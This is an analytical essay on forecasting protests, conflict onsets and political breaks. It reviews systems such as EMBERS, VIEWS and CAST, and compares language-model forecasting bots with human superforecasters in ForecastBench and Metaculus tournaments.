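In June 2013 a rise in Brazilian bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off the country's largest protests in years. The 2014 paper reports that EMBERS forecast both the rise and the fall in the number of protests, but the 2016 paper lists the onset among the system's failures. EMBERS missed the first increase in protests, then correctly forecast that they would multiply, spread between cities and draw in the general population.

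About 68% of the warnings that month came from the planned-protest model, which may explain the pattern. Once a movement exists, its organisers post dates and meeting places for the next march, and a program can collect them. One warning came the day before some 5,000 people clashed with police near the stadium in Fortaleza, where Brazil was hosting a football semi-final on 27 June. By then, there had been large protests in the host cities for weeks, and a newspaper reader might also have predicted the clash.

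Venezuela is a better example of early warning. Protests began there in January 2014 after the murder of a former Miss Venezuela, and grew in February when students in San Cristóbal protested over an attempted rape on campus. EMBERS picked up some of the first calls to protest in San Cristóbal, though people elsewhere in the country had already been protesting for weeks. It correctly forecast that students would march and the protests would turn violent, and its warnings followed the protests across the country. Ramakrishnan and colleagues first reported this success before MITRE had finished its list for February. The later paper, which had the list, shows warnings and protests rising closely together.

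Muthiah and colleagues also tested EMBERS on surprising protests. They used the previous three months to estimate how many protests of each type to expect from each group in each country, and kept the cases where the actual number was more than five standard deviations higher. EMBERS forecast a larger share of these protests than the simple base-rate model did. But the test counted individual protests by the month, so a system could do well even if it missed the first days of a wave and forecast only the rest.

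Some of EMBERS's failures occurred because its software didn't recognise dates. Users can't easily detect this kind of failure, because few warnings could also mean that a country is calm. In March 2015 about a million Brazilians demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS forecast the start of the protests this time but not their size. Its planned-protest model depends on dates, and the team had recently replaced the software that recognised them. They had adapted the new software to Portuguese by translating its rules for Spanish, which didn't work well enough. In Mexico, protesters advertised a march on 1 December 2014 with the hashtag #1Dmx, which the software did not recognise as a date.

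Twitter helped EMBERS find more protests, but usually at short notice. When the system used only news and blogs, its average lead time rose by 30%, but its recall fell by a third. When it used only social media, its lead time fell by 55%.

Muthiah and colleagues consider planned and recurring protests predictable, but say that for spontaneous ones it is hard to tell which of many provocations will set people off. For rare shocks such as the rise of Islamic State, they write that "it might not be feasible to forecast the beginnings". Kuran's theory would lead us to expect this. EMBERS could find intentions that people had posted, for example as Facebook events, but it would miss people who hid their dislike of the government.

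### The hard problem

EMBERS covered countries where people protest every week. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) studied deadly violence in more than 190 countries and measured how much harder it is to forecast in countries that have had none for years. They counted an onset whenever a month with at least one death from organised violence followed a month with none. This threshold is far lower than the task force's 1,000 deaths, and the definition includes many places where fighting pauses and then resumes.

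In the month after violence stops, it has a nearly 40% chance of starting again. The risk is about 0.5% a month after two years of peace, and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of earlier violence. Forecasters who know only the date of the last death can therefore do very well, but they will be warning governments about countries that everybody already worries about. Mueller and Rauh call forecasting violence in other countries "the hard problem", and count a country as a hard case once it has gone ten years without a death.

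Mueller and Rauh collected more than 4 million articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *The Economist* and two news services, taking those that named a country or its capital in the headline or opening paragraph. A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, sorted the vocabulary into 30 topics that the researchers had not defined in advance. One topic contained "terrorist" and "kill", and another contained "export" and "tariff". For each country and month, they calculated each topic's share of coverage and a running total in which older months counted for less.

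Mueller and Rauh put these shares into a random forest, along with the number of months since the country's last death from conflict, since its last month with at least 50 deaths, and since its last with at least 500. The forest averages the answers of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. They refitted the topics and the forest every month from early 2005 to August 2020, using only what was available at the time, and forecast the following month. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than chance.

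| Information in the model | All onsets | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history only | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text only | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all onsets, three numbers about past violence predicted better than 4 million newspaper articles, and adding the articles to those numbers made no difference. In hard cases, past violence had almost no predictive value, and all the skill came from the text. A study that reported only the results across all onsets would therefore give a very misleading idea of how well the model could warn of a break.

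Before a hard onset, newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as in peaceful months, and less about trade and the economy. The random forest used these shifts by dividing cases mainly by past violence first, then relying more on the news in later splits. Mueller and Rauh also tried adding measures like the task force's, and separately the prices of 60 commodities. Neither addition consistently improved on forecasts made from conflict history and news text.

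Even with a respectable AUC of 0.79, the text model would raise many false alarms because hard onsets are so rare. About 20 onsets occur in every 10,000 hard country-months. If risk scores are bell-shaped, a cut-off that flags 5% of the quiet months will catch about six of those 20 onsets and raise roughly 500 false alarms. A flag therefore raises the risk for the next month from 0.2% to 1.2%. The AUC is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.86.

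Mueller and Rauh calculated when a low risk of conflict is worth acting on. In their example, a conflict does $100 billion of damage, an attempt to prevent it costs $1 billion, and one attempt in four works. If a conflict is coming, each attempt saves $25 billion on average, so trying pays for itself once the risk exceeds 4%. If only one attempt in twenty works, the risk has to exceed 20%. A hard case that starts at 0.2% reaches 4% only if the signs in the news are about twenty times as common before a conflict begins as in quiet months.

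The model's results in individual cases are mixed. It gave no useful warning of the violence in Belarus in August 2020, and its risk estimate rose sharply only afterwards, once the country had recent deaths. In Lesotho, it showed a long period of high risk around a political crisis in 2014. There was gunfire in what officials called a coup attempt, but the conflict database recorded no onset, so the warning counts as a false alarm. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk stayed above 4.7%, the calculated break-even point for intervention, for a long time before anyone died. A government could have used those warnings to prepare, but not to predict the month in which violence would begin.

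The forecasts that Mueller and Rauh's project now publishes online differed in the same way over Venezuela in 2025. The text-only forecast began to rise in August, when American warships deployed off the coast. The forecast that also uses conflict history, which is more accurate overall, jumped only in October, after people had been killed.

### VIEWS and the no-change forecast

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, or VIEWS, forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict. The Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University developed it, and it produces forecasts every month for up to three years ahead, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*. It covers every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, also squares of land about 55 kilometres wide. For 2026 it projected the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan,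 Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which already had armed conflicts.

The VIEWS team has held two forecasting competitions for other researchers. In the first, entrants had to forecast the change in the number of deaths, a task that should favour models that can predict breaks. The organisers compared the entries with a forecast of no change. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entries did worse than this forecast on the usual measures of error. It adds that even very sophisticated models tended "to be surprised by the outbreak of conflicts in previously peaceful locations".

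The result is bad for the models, but they may still have contained some information about change. No one dies in state-based conflict in 87% of country-months, or in 99% of the monthly readings for the small squares, so a forecast of "no change" is usually exactly right. If a model raises its forecast for ten tense countries and violence rises in only one, its score gets slightly worse for each of the other nine. Hegre and colleagues also concluded that complex models with a lot of data were the best single tools for predicting changes.

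In the second competition, teams had to give probabilities for different death tolls. A single forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120, and an aid agency would prepare for these very differently. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts by late June 2024 for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, so nobody could fit a model to the answers. Some teams used neural networks or news topics. One entry drew each country's probabilities from that country's past death tolls, and the organisers described it as unable "by construction" to predict an outbreak.

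The final version of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) added a benchmark called conflictology, which treats each of the past twelve months' death tolls as equally likely for any future month. It gives a country zero chance of conflict after twelve peaceful months, so it cannot forecast an onset there. Even so, PRIO reported that by February 2025, partway through the live contest, conflictology was leading the rankings both for countries and for the small squares. A model that treats countries as moving between different states of conflict was close behind at the country level.

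The main score helps explain this. It measures, in deaths, how far the forecast probabilities were from what happened. Suppose a peaceful country has a true 1% chance of 120 deaths next month. A forecaster who gives exactly those odds can expect a penalty of 1.188, and one who rules out any deaths can expect 1.2, so foreseeing the danger perfectly improves the score by only 1%. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which proposes a rival model, counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025. A single-number forecast that was 10% out on Ukraine would add about 480 points a month to the penalty. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how well teams forecast the size of large wars, although the organisers also use other scores.

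### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer models also get much of their accuracy from data on past violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) introduces HydraNet, a neural network that uses only where and when people were killed before. It outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS, which used many more inputs, including protests and geography. HydraNet did better for all three kinds of violence tested: fighting that involves a state, fighting between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians. Violence spreads from one district to the next, and a model of this kind can learn how. But it has no relevant data in a country where the first sign of trouble is a split in the army or a stolen election.

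*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with ShapeFinder, a model that looks for similar patterns in earlier conflicts, on the border between Kenya and Somalia. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 of the squares and ShapeFinder in eight. Seven squares actually had more than seven deaths. The VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. This is a single example, chosen by people promoting ShapeFinder, from a border where fighting was already going on. It does show that a system can be wrong by carrying past violence forward even when a conflict is getting calmer.

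World Bank researchers Mahony, Vemuru and colleagues used news, social media, satellite images, and economic and climate data to forecast changes in conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Their paper, *AI for Social Risk Forecasting and Explanation*, reports accuracies of 63% to 76%. How good that is depends on how often the level of conflict changed. The country had also been at war for years, so the result is little evidence of whether the method can forecast the start of a war.

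### CAST and the people who use the forecasts

Another widely used system, CAST, comes from ACLED, a non-profit in Wisconsin that pays about 150 researchers around the world to record riots, battles, crackdowns and gang fights. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) describes how CAST combines ACLED's event counts with indicators such as infant mortality and peace talks to forecast organised political violence up to six months ahead. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST.

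The most prominent CAST success in that article is a forecast for the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023, which correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings. But criminal factions had already been fighting in Ceará, and anyone who publishes many forecasts can find some that were exactly right. To judge CAST properly, one would need to compare its whole record with that of a forecast that repeats the previous months' counts. ACLED's chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, which suggests that the simple forecast would be hard to beat.

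Corrado Scognamillo works in the crisis-risk unit of the UN Development Programme, which has adopted VIEWS. His team finds only three publicly available models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only once conflict has begun. He told The Economist in May 2026 that all the models appear unreliable at predicting the onset of new conflicts. He thinks the data often miss what sets off a crisis. For example, inequality may grow for years without trouble until people begin to see it differently.

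Mueller and Rauh's model can score 0.79 on hard cases and still be unreliable. It ranks peaceful countries by risk much better than chance, but an official who received 500 false alarms for every six correct warnings would stop reading them. A foundation deciding where to spend a prevention budget over several years could tolerate far more errors than an embassy deciding whether to evacuate this month.

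More data might improve the forecasts, but Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, told The Economist that disinformation campaigns are making social media less useful for prediction. Scognamillo worries that a forecast of unrest will tempt some governments to crack down before any unrest begins, and the crackdown would then appear in the next year's data as state violence.

Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, largely agrees about onset. In a 2025 article for CIDOB, a Barcelona think tank, he wrote that researchers have no reliable data for forecasting new armed conflicts with certainty, because they rarely have access to negotiations between leaders and can't measure how the people involved see their situation. He argued that structural factors such as poverty and political systems still help to rank countries by risk. His example was Ethiopia, which headed his team's list of potential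 wars for 2010 to 2050 long before fighting broke out in Tigray in 2020. But a PRIO study with forecasts for the same forty years gave Syria less than a 0.05% chance of violence, according to MIT Technology Review. The study was published in 2011, and Syria's civil war began in March of that year.

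## People and language models in general forecasting tournaments

Hegre complained that statistical models have no data on how the people in a conflict see their situation. Someone who reads the news can at least guess at it. A reader who learns that a general has refused an order, or that a president's family has left the country, can raise a probability without waiting for the next database update. Language models can use such reports too, because they take in ordinary text. Over the past fifteen years, researchers have tested first people and then language models in tournaments that score their probabilities on many questions about the near future.

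### The Good Judgment Project

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political predictions and checking which came true. The experts did barely better than "dart-throwing chimps", as the columnist Harford (2026) puts it in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* To find out whether anyone could do better, IARPA, the agency that later funded EMBERS, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the university teams, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers online and asked them, for example, whether a certain leader would lose office by a certain date. The volunteers could revise their probabilities as often as they liked, and the project gave them Brier scores.

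After the first year, the project named roughly the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. They pulled further ahead in the second year, whereas most of them would have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. The project continued to select new superforecasters after each season.

They did well on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness, but their habits mattered too. They revised their forecasts often, usually by small amounts, and took the difference between 3% and 6% seriously. They tended to start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case. In the project's randomised experiments, a short course on probability and working in a team each made volunteers more accurate.

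This process selected people for their average score across many questions. Most of the dramatic events in forecasting questions don't happen by the deadline, so a volunteer could earn a place largely by being sceptical of alarming headlines. A talent for spotting political breaks would also have helped, but on too few questions to raise the average much.

### How a language-model forecaster works

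Cassi, a forecasting company, runs one of the most accurate AI systems. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) describes its method. To forecast whether a country's president will still be in office on 1 July, the system first breaks the question into smaller ones, which might include whether the army is loyal, whether parliament has called an impeachment vote, and how often presidents of that country have left early. It turns these into search queries, collects articles and discards those that are old or irrelevant.

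Several language models then read what is left and make forecasts. In the version that Bastani and colleagues covered, these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. This can work better than simple averaging because the last model may detect mistakes, such as a forecast based on an article about a different president.

When the question comes from a prediction market or forecasting site, Cassi's system also compares its answer with the market price. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

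A much simpler system did equally well at the time. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question and tools for searching the web, searching posts on X and running code, then averaged eight of the model's forecasts.

Metaculus runs dozens of bots that differ mainly in the language model they use. Each one gets a summary of the news and a prompt of about 30 lines. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo. The bot does this five times and combines the answers.

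Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy because different errors partly cancel, but it can also hide a warning. If nine forecasts put the chance of a coup at 3% and one puts it at 40%, the median is 3% and the average is 6.7%. Most of the time the lone high forecast will be wrong, which is why the median does well in tournaments. When the high forecast is right, though, someone who sees only the combined figure won't know that one forecast was much higher than the rest.

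Many systems finish with recalibration, which corrects a forecaster's habit of being too timid or too bold. The usual method, Platt scaling, turns a probability $p$ into a new probability $p'$ by the rule

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to give the best scores on past questions. If a system's forecasts were too close to 50%, $b$ will be above 1. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1.5$, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and a forecast of 4% becomes 0.8%. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found that this kind of correction improved its bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, a large gain by the standards of this field. Cassi's developers skip the step because they find that current models are already well calibrated.

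Recalibration could make forecasts of political breaks less accurate. A developer fits $a$ and $b$ to hundreds of ordinary questions, and if the system's probabilities on those were too close to 50%, the correction will push all its low probabilities lower. If its 4% forecasts for coups were already right, the correction will make them too low by a factor of nearly five. The past questions will include too few coups for anyone to notice the error.

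Capping forecasts is a cruder habit with the opposite effect. In a survey of bot makers after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize winners said they kept their bot's forecasts between a minimum and a maximum. They do this because a log score penalizes a confident mistake so heavily that one misread article can undo months of work. The limits also leave some probability on events that the system would otherwise give almost no chance. Raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2% improves the expected log score whenever the true chance is above about 0.6%.

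The same survey suggests that good bots depend heavily on base rates. Of the top 15, 40% said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. The survey had only 39 respondents and can't establish that using base rates caused the success, but the result is consistent with the Good Judgment Project's findings about human forecasters.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems. All its questions are about the future, so no system can have read the answers. About half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia figures and ACLED's counts of political violence. The others are market questions, taken from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

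The superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty. A score of 0.10 on hard questions can count as better than 0.08 on easy ones, so the ranking depends on estimating correctly how hard each set was.

In January 2026 the superforecasters were still first, 0.017 Brier points ahead of Cassi and xAI. Bastani and colleagues put this at about one year of progress and projected that AI would catch up in November, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In March, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters had 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system had 75.8. These numbers are on a scale called the Brier Index. For an average Brier score $B$, the index is

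$$100\,(1 - \sqrt{B}),$$

so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100. The March scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, which is a considerable difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI had already matched them on dataset questions in May. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. The institute considers this result more meaningful because market questions more often concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up many numbers and working out base rates.

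"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the system at least this far behind about 41% of the time. The xAI and DeepMind systems had p-values of about 0.15. They may well be slightly worse than the superforecasters, but there isn't enough data to tell.

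In October Harford reported overall scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI. The difference in Brier score is 0.0006. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models with no special forecasting tools scored a little over 61.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a fresh comparison between people and current systems. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

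### FutureEval

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Its tournament, FutureEval, compares ten bots with ten of its Pros, chosen for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it with each other. The bots get the last hour and a half and can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't decide which bots are on the team.

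For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability $p_{\text{bots}}$ and the Pros gave it $p_{\text{Pros}}$, the bots' score on that question is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}.$$

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The newest figures in the table come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the others come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The interval for summer 2026 is approximate, calculated from the p-value of 0.935.

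| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. If the Pros gave it 50%, for example, the bots would give it 41%. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%, and by summer it was 0.3%. The bots had shown no clear improvement over the first four seasons, so this much progress in under a year surprised many people who follow these contests.

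The spring comparison covered 99 questions. The Pros beat the bots on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The Pros did slightly better on yes-or-no questions, which matter most here because whether a government will fall is normally a yes-or-no question. The bots scored −2.51 against the Pros on the 63 questions of that type and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions. They were ahead, with 3.47, only on questions with a numerical answer, such as the price of petrol in April. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The gap of 2.51 is also small, meaning that the bots gave the outcome about 2.5% less probability than the Pros did.

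Individual Pros still look stronger than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, although Wilson reports that four did in summer. Adding bots to a team doesn't help beyond a certain point, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

Metaculus points out that its Pros use language models too. A tie in 2026 is therefore between AI systems working alone and skilled people who can use such systems, which makes it more impressive than a tie with unaided people.

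### The Metaculus Cup

Anybody can enter the Metaculus Cup, including bots, though bots can't win prizes. In the spring 2026 Cup, the highest-ranked of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But most entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also came 33rd, in the bottom half.

Specialised systems did much better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that one from the forecasting company Preseen finished third that spring. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, and a bot called laertes was first. De Neufville works with Preseen but cautions that these contests are closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

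A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because of how much work a system can do in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville thinks people often use judgement as a shortcut because a full analysis would take them a week, and that AI doesn't need the shortcut.

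A system that reads local newspapers in forty languages might find reports of the first strikes in a provincial town before any foreign analyst does, which could help it anticipate some political breaks. It would still miss opinions that people keep to themselves.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI. In July it responded to the ForecastBench announcement with *Not So Fast*, a list of objections. One is that the superforecasters' forecasts in the contest all date from July 2024, two years earlier. Another is that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas the company's forecasters normally argue with each other and revise.

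The Forecasting Research Institute concedes much of the point about the baseline's age. It says that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead. But an old baseline can't explain the results of FutureEval, where the Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same weeks and could talk to each other. *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". The spring result, which Metaculus published in September, no longer showed them ahead by a large margin.

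The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is also weaker than it sounds, because ForecastBench compares language models with the median of the superforecasters' answers rather than with individual forecasters, and the median of a crowd usually beats most of its members. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that this is unfair to the language models, because a single model has to compete with a whole crowd. Discussion would probably have made the superforecasters more accurate still.

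The missing updates matter more for political breaks. In the week before Assad fell, much of a forecast's value depended on how quickly it changed. FutureEval doesn't measure that speed either, because it scores a single forecast at the moment a question closes.

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that nobody has established how far the leading systems make their own forecasts rather than follow market prices. An earlier test by the institute had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prices it was shown. Cassi's review step also pulls its answers towards the market. In August, *The Copier Line*, a separate analysis of ForecastBench by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), found no entrant, human or machine, that clearly beat the price it had been given.

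Following the market is a sensible way to get a good score if the aim is an accurate forecast. It is less useful for warning of political breaks, because a system that copies the market will miss the ones traders don't expect, such as Assad's fall.

The company's evidence for its own forecasters comes mostly from forecasts of US central bank decisions. *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast interest-rate decisions as well as the market but no better, and relied on market-based trackers to do so. In September 2025, by contrast, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders moved towards thinking that rate rises were over, but the superforecasters kept their forecasts steady.

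The superforecasters were right both times, but in each case they gained by ignoring noise and doubting that a surprise was coming. The same doubt would just as easily lower their scores when a surprise is coming. A forecast of 100% would also have received an infinite log penalty if the bank had left rates alone.

Superforecasters had expected AI to take longer. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. Five months later, AI had roughly matched it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of those who gave early dates said beating the baseline wouldn't mean much, because they thought the questions favoured machines and that, with so many systems entering, one would eventually pass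 it by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation now that systems from three companies have come close to the baseline and FutureEval's results point the same way.

Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, told the New York Times that when data are sparse and things are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". That may be true, but a superforecaster who starts from a base rate also relies on the past. To show which of them relies on it too much, the tournaments would need enough questions on which the past was a bad guide.

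### What the questions are about

General forecasting tournaments have very few questions about political breaks. The spring FutureEval questions opened between 7 January and 15 April 2026 and resolved by the end of May, so none covered more than five months. Politics, geopolitics and elections were three of seventeen subjects, alongside sport, space and cryptocurrencies. Typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Of the yes-or-no questions in the full bot tournament, 67% resolved to no.

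Even a tournament only about coups would include few coup attempts. If all 63 shared yes-or-no questions in spring had asked whether a particular country would have a coup attempt within four months, we would expect 0.84 attempts at the historical rate of four per hundred country-years. Question writers prefer countries already in the news, so the actual number would be somewhat higher, but still too small to judge a forecaster on.

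ForecastBench has many more questions, but half of them come from data series. Good Judgment notes that the institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The ACLED questions do concern political violence, and some market questions must have concerned governments at risk. But neither organisation publishes separate scores for revolts, coups or upset elections.

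Much of the skill in forecasting ordinary political questions lies in recognising what is nearly certain. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* by comparing politics with sport. The best team in a league might have a 90% chance of beating the worst, while the chance that the United States won't bomb Canada next month is well above 99%. A forecaster who knows that the United States is more likely to bomb Iran than Canada has already earned a good part of the available score. This is real knowledge, but like the task force's rankings, it helps little with timing.

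Language models' accuracy seems to vary a lot by subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*) tested four older models, without search, on 25 questions in each of six subjects. The models picked the right answer 84% to 88% of the time in geopolitics, compared with 64% to 72% in domestic politics and 40% to 56% in finance. The geopolitics scores may be high only because little happened.

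Giving the models news articles sometimes made their forecasts worse. One model predicted that American tariffs on China would not rise above 150% by the end of June 2025. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it wrongly predicted that they would. GPT-4.1's accuracy on geopolitics fell from 88% to 76% when it had the news, though GPT-5's stayed at 84%, and newer systems are probably better at discounting rumours. A developer who sees such mistakes will naturally train the system to react less to such reports. That improves forecasts on most questions, but an average score can't show whether it makes them worse on the rare occasions when the rumours are true.

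A single break could have changed the spring FutureEval result. Suppose the Pros had given a coup 20%, the bots had given it 3%, and the coup had happened. The bots would have lost 190 points on that question, or 1.9 points per question averaged over all 99, more than the whole gap of 1.25. If no coup had happened, the bots would have gained about 19 points, so it would have taken about ten such false alarms to cancel the Pros' gain from one coup. People could therefore be much better at breaks and slightly worse at everything else, or the reverse, and still tie with the bots on the overall score.

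The best AI systems' parity with people in these tournaments is good evidence about ordinary questions, such as whether a bill will pass by March or an election will take place on schedule. On such questions, these systems are now about as reliable as very good human forecasters, and much cheaper and faster. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that they equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. For Alexander, the open problem is how quickly this success fades on other kinds of questions.

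People and machines can also perform equally well because they make the same mistakes. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year, and then it did. This example is from mathematics rather than politics, but it shows how two groups can agree closely and score well on most questions, yet both be badly wrong in a field where the recent past is no longer a good guide.

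## People and language models on revolts, coups and sudden escalation

Political experts have often ruled out things that then happened. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about two decades of predictions by 284 experts. Events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they considered certain or nearly certain did not happen about a quarter of the time.

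Tetlock's 15% figure covers all the outcomes that experts ruled out, including the status quo, so it isn't the share of revolutions they miss. For example, an expert who felt sure in 1990 that Quebec would soon leave Canada would have called a united Canada impossible, and been wrong when Quebec stayed. The questions usually had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Someone who ruled out answers at random would have been wrong a third of the time, so the experts did know something.

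The 15% is better evidence that people assign zero probability too often. Suppose the experts gave every "impossible" event a probability of exactly 0. Replacing each zero with 15% would improve their average Brier score on those events only from 0.15 to 0.13, but it would lower their log score from infinity to 0.42.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Several forecasting sites had open questions on whether Russia would invade Ukraine weeks before the invasion on 24 February 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022) reviewed the forecasts a few days into the war. Metaculus had the chance of an invasion at 44% on 31 January and 49% on 2 February. Manifold, where people bet play money, was at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the troops crossed the border. The commentator Richard Hanania put the chance at 65% on 2 February and had raised it to 95% by the eve of the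 war.

These are high numbers for such a rare kind of event. To go from a 1% chance to 44%, a forecaster would need evidence about 78 times as likely to appear before an invasion as otherwise. There was a lot of evidence in this case. Hanania cited satellite images of Russian troop movements and reports that negotiations were going nowhere, and American officials were openly warning of an attack. Unlike tanks on a border, the people who would join a protest if their neighbours did can't be counted.

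Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, found it hard to say which site did best because their questions had different end dates. Good Judgment's superforecasters reacted most to the news. The crowd at INFER, which later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, hardly reacted, and its forecast drifted upwards. Alexander thought Metaculus looked better than the superforecasters but couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the questions' wording.

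Once the war had begun, forecasters expected too much change. The table shows forecasts from its first days.

| Event | Site | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv falls by 1 April 2022 | Metaculus | 69% | It held |
| At least three of six big cities fall by 1 June | Metaculus | 71% | Two fell |
| Zelensky is no longer president on 22 April | Polymarket | 58% | Still president |
| Putin is no longer president the following February | Metaculus | 29% | Still president |

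The first three rows mostly reflect the same mistake, underestimating Ukrainian resistance, so they shouldn't count as three separate failures. Still, the people who had foreseen the invasion were not much better at predicting what came next. Hanania expected no insurgency. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer who had also predicted the invasion, expected Ukraine's resistance to last a week. By contrast, the strategist Edward Luttwak correctly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, but wrongly concluded from this that Putin would not try.

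### Forecasts for Syria and Iran

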